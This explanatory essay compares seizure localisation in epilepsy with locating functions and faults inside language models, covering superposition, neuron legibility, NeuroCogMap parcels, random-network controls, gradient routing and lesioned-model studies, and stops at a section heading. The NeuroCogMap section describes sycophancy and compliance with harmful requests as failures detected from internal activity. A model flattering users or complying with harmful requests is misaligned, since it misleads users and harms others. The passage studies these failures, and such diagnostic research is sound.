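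A doctor can misjudge where an insular seizure starts even if it hasn't spread, because the insula can produce a rising feeling in the stomach by itself. A doctor who assumes the more common temporal source will sometimes operate in the wrong place. *Insular Involvement in Cases of Epilepsy Surgery Failure* describes 14 patients whose doctors found signs of an insular source when they investigated why surgery had failed. The insular involvement was definite in six patients and probable in eight. Five of the 14 had stomach sensations.

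Insular seizures also spread easily. *Indications, Techniques, and Outcomes of Robot-Assisted Insular Stereo-Electro-Encephalography* explains that they can mimic frontal, temporal and parietal seizures. It cites a recommendation to put electrodes in the insula whenever a patient's symptoms do not match those expected from the suspected onset zone, especially if the MRI is normal.

Cleveland Clinic's *Decoding the Insula* (2026) summarises the clinic's study of 45 people, the largest group so far with insular seizures confirmed by implanted electrodes. Twenty had had an unsuccessful operation before anyone identified the insula as the source. The researchers reviewed videos of 440 seizures, noted 94 symptoms and signs with their timing, and compared these with the electrode recordings.

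Thirty-nine of the 45 patients had auras. The six without auras all had seizures that began in the front (anterior) part of the insula. Every patient whose seizures began in the rear had an aura, most often a painless tingling on one side. The type of aura changed from front to back. Seizures that began at the very front produced no aura, those from the next area back produced vague or hard-to-describe feelings and changes in thinking, those from farther back produced smells and tastes, and those from towards the rear produced bodily sensations, sounds and stomach feelings. Painful sensations occurred only when seizures began in the upper part of the insula, which fits the case of the woman whose aura was a pain in her left side.

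Timing also helped. Simple hand or arm movements in the first third of a seizure suggested that it began at the back, while grunting, blinking or chewing later in the seizure suggested that it began at the front.

So a missing aura can be informative, but only after a doctor has good reason to suspect the insula. In the Seoul series, 75 of the 300 patients had no aura, and 51 of those had seizures from the frontal lobe or the outer temporal lobe. Six patients are also too few to show how reliable the pattern is.

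### Laughing seizures

In gelastic seizures, people suddenly laugh, with or without feeling amused. Others can see the laughter, so it is not strictly an aura, but like an aura, it can point to the wrong brain region.

One well-known cause is a hypothalamic hamartoma, a rare developmental growth in the hypothalamus, deep at the base of the brain. *Electrophysiological properties and seizure networks in hypothalamic hamartoma* describes how recordings misled doctors treating it. Scalp electrodes gave little useful information. In a study of eight patients, surgeons then placed electrodes inside the skull, but only in the cortex. The recorded seizures seemed to start there, yet removing that cortex did not control them. Teams in Grenoble, Marseille and London later put electrodes into the growth itself, in seven patients altogether, and found that it could generate the laughing seizures. The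 earlier team could not have seen this with electrodes only in the cortex. One electrode will always pick up a seizure before the others, even if the seizure began somewhere that none of them covers.

Stimulation supports the later finding. In *One-Stage High-Density Focal Stereo-Array SEEG-Guided Radiofrequency Thermocoagulation*, applying current to the growth reproduced laughing seizures in all six children, but none of their other seizure types. According to *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus*, those other seizures may start in the frontal, temporal or insular cortex, so one patient can have several sources, and clinicians have to locate the source of each seizure type separately. Researchers have not settled how activity in the growth leads to laughter, according to the same review. Some think it passes through the thalamus to the brainstem, or through connections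 with the cerebellum.

A doctor who hears about laughing seizures should look for a growth called a hamartoma in the hypothalamus, but may well not find one. In *A clinical evaluation of gelastic and dacrystic seizures*, only two of eight patients who laughed with mirth had a hamartoma, and four had normal MRI scans.

### The checks, from scan to surgery

Because a symptom can mislead in these ways, doctors check the location it suggests with a series of tests, generally leaving the riskier ones until last.

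An MRI scan can show a scar, a tumour or a malformation. Cao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *The localization and lateralization of fear aura and its surgical prognostic value*, studied 146 people who had epilepsy surgery in Beijing, and 118 of them had a visible abnormality. In the Seoul series, about 70 per cent of patients with a visible abnormality became free of disabling seizures, compared with 46 per cent of those without one. But the abnormality may not match the epileptogenic zone. *Shared clinical and neural features of PTSD, dissociative disorders, and limbic epilepsy* notes that a lesion may be one part of a wider epileptic network, and that sometimes only part of the lesion belongs to that network.

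Scalp EEG records electrical activity through the skull, usually over several days, while a camera films the patient. The doctors in Seoul waited until they had captured at least three typical seizures. The method works poorly for deep sources, and it showed no epileptic discharges in nearly a third of the Cleveland Clinic patients. Many hospitals add scans of the brain's metabolism or blood flow at this stage.

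If the evidence still leaves more than one candidate region, surgeons can put electrodes inside the skull, as they did in 63 of the 146 Beijing patients. These recordings are far more precise, but they cover only the places the team chose in advance, and the aura often influences that choice. A misleading aura can therefore lead to a misleading recording. This might have happened with the woman whose first set of electrodes only partly covered her insula.

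With the electrodes in place, doctors can apply current and ask whether the patient feels the usual aura. Moon and colleagues tested whether a yes means that the doctors have found the aura's source. They applied current in bursts of five to seven seconds, raising the strength until the patient responded, the current set off abnormal activity, or it reached 15 milliamps. They counted an aura only if no such activity followed, because otherwise a distant region might have produced it.

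Of 134 patients who normally had auras, 29 (21.6 per cent) felt theirs during stimulation. Visual and bodily auras were the easiest to reproduce, and the team managed to evoke a stomach aura in only one person. For 27 of these patients the researchers could compare the stimulated site with the place where seizures began:

| Where stimulation reproduced the aura | Patients |
|---|---|
| In the seizure onset zone | 5 |
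| In an area of early spread | 16 |
| Somewhere more distant | 6 |

The current usually reproduced the aura one step along the route from the onset, as the definition of the symptomatogenic zone would suggest. Removing that site made no visible difference either. Nine of the 15 patients whose surgeons removed all of it (60 per cent) became free of disabling seizures, as did five of the eight whose surgeons left it alone (63 per cent). These results show no sign of a benefit, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest one.

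Provoking a patient's whole typical seizure may locate the onset zone better than provoking the aura alone. *Electrical Stimulation-Induced Seizures and Breathing Dysfunction* finds some evidence that provoked seizures can identify this zone, but few studies relate them to surgical results, and hospitals differ in how they stimulate.

The final check is whether surgery stops the seizures. In the Seoul series, 61.3 per cent of patients were free of disabling seizures after an average follow-up of more than eight years. The figure in Beijing was 75.3 per cent after a median of 31 months, and among the 39 insular patients who had surgery at Cleveland Clinic it was 51.3 per cent after nearly three years. The groups differ too much to compare the hospitals fairly. Cao and colleagues cite long-term studies in which between 35 and 62 per cent of patients were free of seizures ten years after surgery,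 and note that success rates have not improved much in recent decades. So even after all the other checks, the conclusion about location is often wrong or incomplete.

Surgical success is also an imprecise test of location. Nearly half of the Beijing patients had the front two thirds of a temporal lobe removed, together with the amygdala and hippocampus. If the seizures stop after that, the removed tissue contained something essential to them, but nobody can say which part mattered. If they continue, the surgeon may have chosen the wrong place or removed too little of the right one.

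### An aura can locate a seizure without predicting a cure

Cao and colleagues studied whether an aura of fear helps clinicians locate where seizures start and predict prognosis. They counted only sudden fear that came without context at the start of a seizure, and excluded fear of the seizure itself. Thirty-one of their 146 patients had this kind of aura.

To study location, the team used the 110 patients who became free of disabling seizures, because surgery had confirmed the site only in those patients. Twenty-four of them had fear auras. Of these, fifteen had temporal lobe epilepsy, seven had frontal lobe epilepsy, and two had seizures from areas bordering the occipital lobe. Fear thus suggested a temporal or frontal source, although such sources were common anyway. They accounted for 92 per cent of the patients with fear and 75 per cent of all 110. Fear auras did not indicate which hemisphere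 was involved.

Patients who had fear were about as likely to become free of disabling seizures as those who did not (77 per cent compared with 75 per cent). Everyone in the study had already been through the full evaluation, and doctors had recommended surgery only where the evidence as a whole supported it, so patients without fear presumably had other evidence that was just as good. The outcome of surgery also depends on whether the surgeon can remove enough of the epileptogenic zone, and an aura doesn't show how far that zone extends.

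Evidence is mixed on whether patients who have auras of any kind do better after surgery. In Seoul, 65 per cent of patients with an aura did well, against 49 per cent of those without, but the difference was no longer clear once Moon and colleagues accounted for MRI findings and other factors. In Beijing, the two rates were nearly identical.

### Epilepsy as a disease of networks

Many researchers now think the epileptogenic zone is a set of connected regions that generate seizures together, rather than a single point of origin. Inner temporal seizures, for example, arise in a network that includes the hippocampus, the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and the tip of the temporal lobe, which would explain why seizures from these structures produce such similar symptoms. Russo, Arbune and colleagues (2019) therefore argue in *The localizing value of epileptic auras* that doctors need to understand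 how regions connect to interpret an aura. Surgery can still work if the network view is right, because removing one essential region can stop the rest from generating seizures.

If symptoms belong to networks, damage in different places might cause the same symptom by disturbing the same network. Lesion network mapping is a method for finding such networks. Researchers mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain. They then find the regions normally connected to each lesion site using a connectome, a map of how strongly activity in each part of the brain rises and falls with activity in every other part, averaged over many healthy people. Finally, they look for regions connected to nearly all the lesion sites.

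Scientific American's *Neuroscience Discovers Power of “Lesion Network Mapping”* describes how researchers collected 29 cases in which a lesion had caused parkinsonism, meaning slow movement, stiffness and tremor. The lesions were in many different places, but none was in the claustrum, a thin sheet of tissue deep in the brain. Even so, 28 of them affected networks that passed through the claustrum.

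Schaper, Nordberg and colleagues (2023) applied the method to epilepsy in *Mapping Lesion-Related Epilepsy to a Human Brain Network*. They compared 76 people who developed epilepsy after a stroke with 625 who did not. Damage to no single region distinguished the groups, but the lesions that led to epilepsy shared an unusual pattern of connections with the basal ganglia and cerebellum, deep structures best known for helping to control movement. Activity at those lesion sites tended to fall when activity in the deep structures rose. The team found the same pattern in four other groups, totalling 772 patients with bleeding, injuries, tumours or the benign growths called tubers. Lesions with stronger connections of this kind carried about 2.8 times the odds of epilepsy. In another 30 patients, who were treated with electrodes in the thalamus, seizures improved more when the stimulated site was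 well connected to these deep structures.

The result concerns who develops epilepsy, so a surgeon could not use it to find where a particular patient's seizures begin. Many of the stroke patients without epilepsy were followed for less than a year, so some may have developed it later.

In January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a critique of the whole method in *Nature Neuroscience*. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that van den Heuvel noticed the published networks for psychosis, addiction, migraine and vertigo looked nearly the same. The team then ran the method on randomly placed imaginary lesions and got essentially the same network. VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026) attributes this to repeated sampling of one standard connectome.

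A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how that can happen. Let C be a table of connection strengths with one row for each brain region, and let ℓ be a list showing how much of a lesion falls in each region. The map for that lesion is ℓC. Averaging over all the patients gives

m = ℓ̄C,

where ℓ̄ is the average lesion. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, ℓ̄ is almost even across the brain, and m is close to the average row of C. That row is the same for every disorder, and it mainly shows which regions have many strong connections.

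Defenders of the method reply that good studies already correct for this by using a comparison group. In the same notation, the difference between patients and controls is (ℓ̄₁ − ℓ̄₂)C, and the shared part cancels out. Schaper and colleagues made this comparison and then checked the result in new patients, so the critique is weaker against their study than against studies that only overlay lesion maps. Two members of that team, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, reanalysed their own data after the critique appeared and concluded that the method was sound. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that van den Heuvel does not accept that further tests can solve the problem, because every map still comes from the same connectome. František Váša, a neuroscientist who has not used the method, thinks the truth is "somewhere in between".

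Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, keeping the lesions' sizes, shapes and degree of overlap, and accepted a region only if the real lesions were connected to it more consistently than the random ones. Lesions that cause visual problems still mapped to the visual cortex, and those that cause amnesia still mapped to the hippocampus and cingulate cortex. No region passed the test for migraine, although that data set had only 11 locations. The random and mixed sets of lesions also produced no regions, as they should. The method can therefore find real networks, but some published ones may be artefacts. The team did not test epilepsy.

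A symptom map for a language model will need a similar control. Because the layers share a residual stream, damage in many unrelated places may disturb the same later components. A component that is often disturbed in such experiments could be central to the fault, or it could receive input from almost everywhere. Damaging components at random would show how often it is disturbed by chance.

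## Whether functions have fixed places inside language models

An aura of flashing lights helps a doctor find the source of a seizure because the brain handles vision in much the same place in everyone. Nobody assigns places to functions in an ordinary language model. Training starts from random weights and adjusts all of them together. The ability to recall capital cities might end up in a few neurons or spread across thousands, and training the model again might put it somewhere else.

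### Superposition

Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. Suppose a model has only two neurons with which to represent three features: French text, tax law and football. It could use these patterns:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

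The patterns can be drawn as three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adds the results. When the model reads French text about neither tax nor football, the two neurons' activity is (1, 0). The score for French is 1, and the scores for tax law and football are both −0.5. If later layers treat negative scores as zero, as many networks do, they recover the correct values of 1 for French and 0 for the other two, using two neurons to represent three features.

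Features interfere with each other when they occur together. French text about tax law gives (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two patterns, so each feature scores only 0.5. If all three features are present, their patterns cancel out and every score is zero. The scheme therefore suits features that rarely coincide, which is true of most topics in ordinary text. Real models also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for far more directions than dimensions if each pair can overlap slightly.

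If neuron 2 fails and always outputs zero, French text still scores 1. But tax law and football both produce the activity (−0.5, 0), which scores 0.25 for each of those two features, so the model can no longer distinguish them. If neuron 1 fails instead, the model can no longer detect French, and the scores for the other two features drop to 0.75.

One faulty neuron could disturb several unrelated behaviours. An engineer who saw a model confuse tax law with football would find no link between the subjects, because they share a neuron only by an accident of training. Another training run might pair football with French, and a symptom map from the first model would then be wrong for the second. A map of a single model could still work. An odd combination of failures might even be good evidence there, since few neurons would produce exactly that combination.

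### The case that neurons are mostly legible

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this view. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and had earlier helped produce some of that evidence.

Much of the evidence that unrelated features share neurons came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed a clear example. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both have. In another example, which Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, the network seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. When Cammarata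 looked again, no later neuron used that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with that structure.

Researchers had understood almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames this on weak tools and flaws in the network's design. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

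Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests superposition more directly. If superposition occurs, a network short of neurons should combine unrelated things in the same neuron. He found instead that the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

Many neurons in language models still look odd. Cammarata's explanation is that they start with one meaning and extend it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated functions.

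Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction separately. About 90 per cent of these directions had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. He acknowledges that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activity is included.

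Other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. That could be true even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how a million of them work together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how important combinations of neurons are.

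Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Goodfire published in November. For each piece of text, they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations under study, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single kind of function or one kind that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only that description, another model was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing passages that made the neuron fire from random text. The descriptions work best for a neuron's strongest activity, and the team agrees that some neurons have unrelated functions.

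Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it fire. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel, and also when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron's inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but its output is the same in both cases. If a fault in this neuron were to cause errors about both the Bible and computer security, an engineer could find the connection by comparing the missing words.

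Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that features probably overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. The stream needs more compression because it must carry whatever any later layer will use, and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, a broken neuron should usually cause related failures, but a disturbance in the stream could affect unrelated features.

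### Legible neurons can still be too numerous

A function can be hard to locate even if every neuron involved is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an engineer who found them could see why they mattered, but no single neuron stored the fact.

Larger models also need more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each token, it kept only the most active neurons and measured how many the model needed to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent, the figure from the Goodfire paper. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest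 model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose about sixfold from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, but only 1.4-fold in the Granite family, which covers a narrower range of sizes.

This experiment measures how many neurons a model uses but does not test whether each has one job. It still matters for diagnosis because a symptom of ordinary strength does little to single out one attention head among 1,000, and far less to single out one neuron among 286,000. A symptom map for a language model would therefore need larger units.

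### NeuroCogMap: grouping features into 270 parcels

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) proposed such units, starting from sparse autoencoder features. For Gemma2-2B, the paper's main model, the autoencoders supplied 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total.

The team ran the model on question-and-answer examples from many benchmarks and recorded how active each feature was in each sentence of the answers. They discarded features that rarely fired or fired on almost everything. They then grouped the remaining features according to which sentences activated them, with a small penalty for combining features from distant layers. The researchers call these groups parcels, after the parcels neuroscientists divide the cortex into.

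The researchers chose the number of parcels by trying every multiple of ten up to 300. They scored each version on how well the groups separated, how well a short description fitted each group, and how little the descriptions repeated one another. The version with 270 parcels scored highest.

A NeuroCogMap parcel is roughly a list of features that tend to work together. The features may come from several layers, and the parcel has no continuous location the way a parcel of cortex does in brain tissue. An engineer can still act on it, because each feature has a known layer and direction.

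To check that the parcels were coherent, the team took the ten texts that activated each parcel most strongly and used another model to measure how similar in meaning they were. The average similarity was 0.638 for texts from the same parcel and 0.433 for texts from different parcels, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Some of that gap was inevitable, because the team had built the parcels from features that respond to the same sentences.

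A language model then wrote a description of each parcel and a label, such as "Country Identification". The descriptions were better than random groupings at predicting which parcels would be active on 40 new datasets.

The suppression tests are stronger evidence, since they show what the parcels do. The researchers had linked each parcel to capabilities such as verification or causal reasoning. To suppress a parcel, they changed the residual stream *h* to

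h′ = h − Σ m_f d_f,

where the sum runs over the features in the parcel, *d_f* is the direction of feature *f*, and *m_f* is the highest activity they had seen from that feature. They then measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability did more damage than suppressing unrelated ones, and the difference was statistically clear (P below 0.01).

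The test has two weaknesses. The formula subtracts each feature's maximum even when the feature is inactive, so it does more than switch the parcel off. The team had also used the effects of similar interventions to help choose the links, so the result is less independent than it seems.

A symptom map would be useful beyond one model only if other models had similar parcels. The researchers matched parcels from Gemma2-2B with parcels from two larger models, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B, based on their descriptions. Activity was more closely correlated in matched parcels than in random pairs, but the researchers describe the organisation as only partly shared.

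### Do different failures have different signatures?

The team compared parcel activity in normal and faulty responses for four kinds of failure. They class hallucination and social bias as faults in how the model selects and combines what it represents, and refusal failure and sycophancy as faults in controlling what it does with that content. Refusal failure means going along with a harmful request, and sycophancy means changing an answer to please the user. These two failures did involve larger differences in the parcels associated with control than in those associated with representation.

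The table shows some of the parcels that differed most in the two failures the paper examines most closely. The researchers tested hallucination on the benchmarks TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, which contains plain factual questions.

| Failure | More active in normal responses | More active in faulty responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on TruthfulQA | Binary Fact-Check, Outcome Detection | Country Identification, Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval |
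| Hallucination on NQ-Open | Country Identification, Geographic Retrieval, Entity Recall | Real-Name and Role Retrieval |
| Refusal failure | Legal-Moral Evaluation, Privacy and Refusal Engine | Illicit Behaviour Processing, Concrete Action Processing |

The Country Identification parcel was more active than normal when the model repeated a misconception and less active than normal when it got a plain factual question wrong. The team interprets this as the model looking things up without checking them in the first case and failing to coordinate its retrieval in the second. An engineer who knew only that the model had given a false answer could not tell whether the parcel had been too active or not active enough. The engineer would also need to know the kind of question, just as a doctor needs to know what sort of bodily sensation a patient felt and where.

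The researchers also built a detector that used these signatures to classify finished responses. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen faulty response higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. For hallucination, the detector averaged 0.681 over six benchmarks in Gemma2-2B and 0.840 in Gemma2-9B-IT. Both results beat the alternatives the team tried, though 0.681 is weak. For refusal failure, the figures were 0.992 and 0.990.

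The near-perfect refusal figures are weaker evidence about causes than they look, because the detector uses activity from while the model was writing its answer. Any parcel that responds to illicit content will be more active while the model writes instructions for a crime than while it writes a refusal. The signature may therefore describe the faulty output rather than whatever produced it.

Changing the parcels' activity is a better test. The team strengthened up to three parcels that were underactive in faulty responses and suppressed up to three that were overactive. In Gemma2-2B this raised the rate of correct refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.3 to 98.6 per cent. Factual accuracy also improved on three benchmarks in both Gemma models. The parcels can influence these behaviours, but that doesn't show that the original fault was in them. A change that made the model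 refuse more often in general would also raise the AdvBench score, and it might make the model refuse harmless requests.

All three models are small by current standards, with two to nine billion parameters, and the team says larger models and other architectures still need testing.

### Plausible structure in untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and if researchers test each one without adjusting for the number of tests, some will seem active by chance.

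*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that tools for studying neural networks can likewise find apparently meaningful patterns where there are none. The researchers took BERT, an older language model, randomised all its weights so that it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activity could partly predict this. Other studies cited in the paper found apparently meaningful sparse autoencoder features in untrained transformers and apparent circuits in random networks.

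Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations in the BERT example. It would not solve the harder cases, in which a result is well above chance but no better than a random network's. A random network can produce above-chance results because its input already has structure. The words "awful" and "superb" enter the network as different vectors, and random layers may keep them different enough for a classifier to separate. A layer can therefore contain information that the network has not learned to use.

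Experiments that intervene on a network can leave researchers with several incompatible explanations that all fit, because a large network may have several pathways that are each enough to produce the same behaviour.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and to trust only results that clearly exceed that baseline. Researchers can also randomise one block at a time or use a partly trained copy. These controls are easy to run on AI models, but neuroscientists have no equivalent because they cannot shuffle the connections in a patient's brain and repeat the scan.

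The warning applies more to the coherence of the NeuroCogMap parcels than to the suppression tests. The coherence could partly reflect structure in the text, and running the same procedure on an untrained Gemma would show how much. The suppression tests are safer because an untrained model can't answer questions, so suppressing parts of it couldn't impair that ability.

With 270 parcels, about 13 would differ between faulty and normal responses by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A strict correction would require a P value below about 0.0002. The published P values for Country Identification are 0.0052 on TruthfulQA and 0.00002 on NQ-Open. If these are uncorrected, only the NQ-Open result meets the stricter threshold, and the apparent reversal between the two kinds of hallucination needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

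### Experts that specialise less than their name suggests

Some models have built-in divisions. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. Some designs also include a shared expert that runs on every token.

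When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no division of experts by subject, such as one for medicine and another for law, although the name "expert" suggests one. The router distributed mathematics and physics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts among the experts in very similar proportions. Its choices depended more on syntax. For example, it tended to send the indentation in computer code to the same experts. Developers also usually train routers to spread the work evenly, which discourages an expert from specializing in one rare subject.

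Newer evidence suggests that some apparent specialisation comes from how the router sorts tokens. inneratom-ai found that neurons inside experts look unusually selective, with their strongest activity falling on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, the researchers replaced the router's groups with groups made by a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Neurons can therefore seem specialised because they receive a narrow range of tokens, even if they could respond to others. The researchers have not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

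They also found that the shared expert affects Goodfire's result. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and kept only 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts. When the shared expert is counted too, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to about 12 per cent for the same limit on loss.

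Even when experts do not specialise neatly, routing helps an engineer narrow the search for a fault, because the router's choices are easy to record and an expert that did not run on a token cannot have made an error while processing it. For a single token, this rules out more than nine tenths of the weights in a model like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The advantage shrinks over a long answer, because different tokens use different experts and an error at one token can affect later ones.

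### Assigning a function to chosen weights during training

Developers can also decide in advance where a function will go. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced a method for this, gradient routing, in 2024. Ordinary training calculates, for each example, how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments, depending on the example:

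w ← w − η m(x) ∘ g(x).

Here *w* is the list of weights, *g(x)* is the gradient for example *x*, *η* is the step size, and *m(x)* is a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the gradient entry by entry. For a text about viruses, a developer could set *m(x)* to one for a reserved block of weights and zero everywhere else. Training on that text would then change only the reserved block, and the developer could later delete the block to remove what the model had learned from the text.

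Labelling every relevant text is impractical, so the method would be of little use if the rest of the model learned the same material from unlabelled texts. Cloud and colleagues found that this happens less than one might expect, because once the reserved block has begun to handle a topic, the model tends to store related material there, even from unlabelled texts.

In December 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version, selective gradient masking, on small models. In one experiment they trained a model on English Wikipedia while confining biology to a reserved set of weights, then removed those weights. When some texts were mislabelled, this gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering the biology texts out of the training data. Restoring the lost knowledge through further training took seven times as many steps as it did after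 a standard method that suppresses knowledge once training is over, which suggests that most of the biology had been in the reserved weights.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. This made the parts responsible for simple tasks much easier to isolate, although training still determined where they were. The researchers found it difficult to make such models larger without making these parts harder to isolate.

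Unlike a neurologist, an engineer whose model was trained with gradient routing would know a function's location before anything went wrong. If removing the biology block stopped a fault, the fault depended on something in that block. But the developer has to specify the function before training, and the hardest failures to diagnose may involve functions that nobody thought to specify.

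## Damaging language models on purpose and reading the symptoms

Damaging a language model on purpose should provide the symptom rates needed to apply Bayes' rule, and several groups tried it in 2026. Most of them took their list of symptoms from aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage, because specialists already have detailed ways to describe the speech errors it causes.

### Artificial aphasias

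In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about one billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Every layer of these models contains seven large weight matrices, four in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block. In the attention block, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. In the feed-forward block, the gate and up matrices set how strongly each neuron fires, and the down matrix turns that activity into the vector the block adds to the residual stream.

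For each lesion, the researchers chose one matrix in one layer and set a random share of its weights to zero:

W′ = W ∘ M.

Here *M* is a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies the weights entry by entry. The share of zeros was 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so the damage varied in severity.

The damaged model then answered 20 prompts from a text-only aphasia test. Some asked for a longer answer, such as a happy childhood memory. Others asked the model to repeat the word "catastrophe", or to say whether people cut grass with an axe. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 possible symptoms. The 2,528 different lesions produced 112,426 scored answers.

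Some of the damage was obvious. When asked to describe a boy pushing a girl, an undamaged Gemma model wrote a plausible short scene. With the key matrix of one middle layer removed, the model kept repeating "The boy is pushing the girl." Without the gate matrix of the first layer, it wrote only "the. the. the." Without the up matrix of another layer, it wrote grammatical but nearly empty sentences, such as "She has a thing."

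The location of the damage mattered as well as the amount. In one check, the researchers deleted the attention key matrices from the first 13 layers of Gemma, and its answers became about 90% shorter on average. Deleting the same number of weights at random left the length unchanged.

### Symptoms by component and depth

Feed-forward damage made answers vague, formulaic or off-topic slightly more often than attention damage did. To measure the overall difference, Roll and colleagues treated each kind of damage as a list of 21 symptom rates and calculated the distance between the two lists. The distance was 3.7 percentage points, about the same as the change from one level of severity to the next. It is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0004), and it grew to 8 points when the whole matrix was missing. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four,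 the real division into feed-forward and attention gave the largest distance.

The differences in individual symptoms are less certain. Of the eight largest, only two, unclear meaning and false starts, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Both were more common after feed-forward damage. The false-start result fits poorly with the paper's summary, which says that attention damage is the kind that tends to impair fluency.

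The choice of scorer also affects which symptoms are recorded. A second model, Gemma 4, agreed with Gemini on 93.6 per cent of the labels in a sample and also found a difference between damage to the key matrices and damage to the feed-forward matrices. But the two scorers largely disagreed about which symptoms made up that difference. A third scorer, from the Qwen family, was even less consistent. Many of these symptoms would therefore fail Tufenkjian and Lüders's test of agreement between observers.

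The depth of the damage had a clearer effect. Missing word endings and function words (such as "the" and "of") peaked when the damage was in the earliest layers, and most problems with meaning peaked when it was in the first half of the network. False starts and distorted words peaked about 60 per cent of the way through. Damage beyond about 70 per cent had almost no effect. The researchers found this order surprising because meaning seems higher-level than the form of words. They suggest that a model may determine grammar and content in its early layers and the details of the text in the layers nearest the output.

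The average symptom profiles of all three model families were very similar (cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.97, where 1 means identical proportions), but this is less informative than it appears because one or two very common symptoms dominate every profile. The difference between feed-forward and attention damage also pointed in the same broad direction in all five models. This result is more relevant to diagnosis, but three families are too few to show that it holds for language models in general.

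### How damaged models differ from people with aphasia

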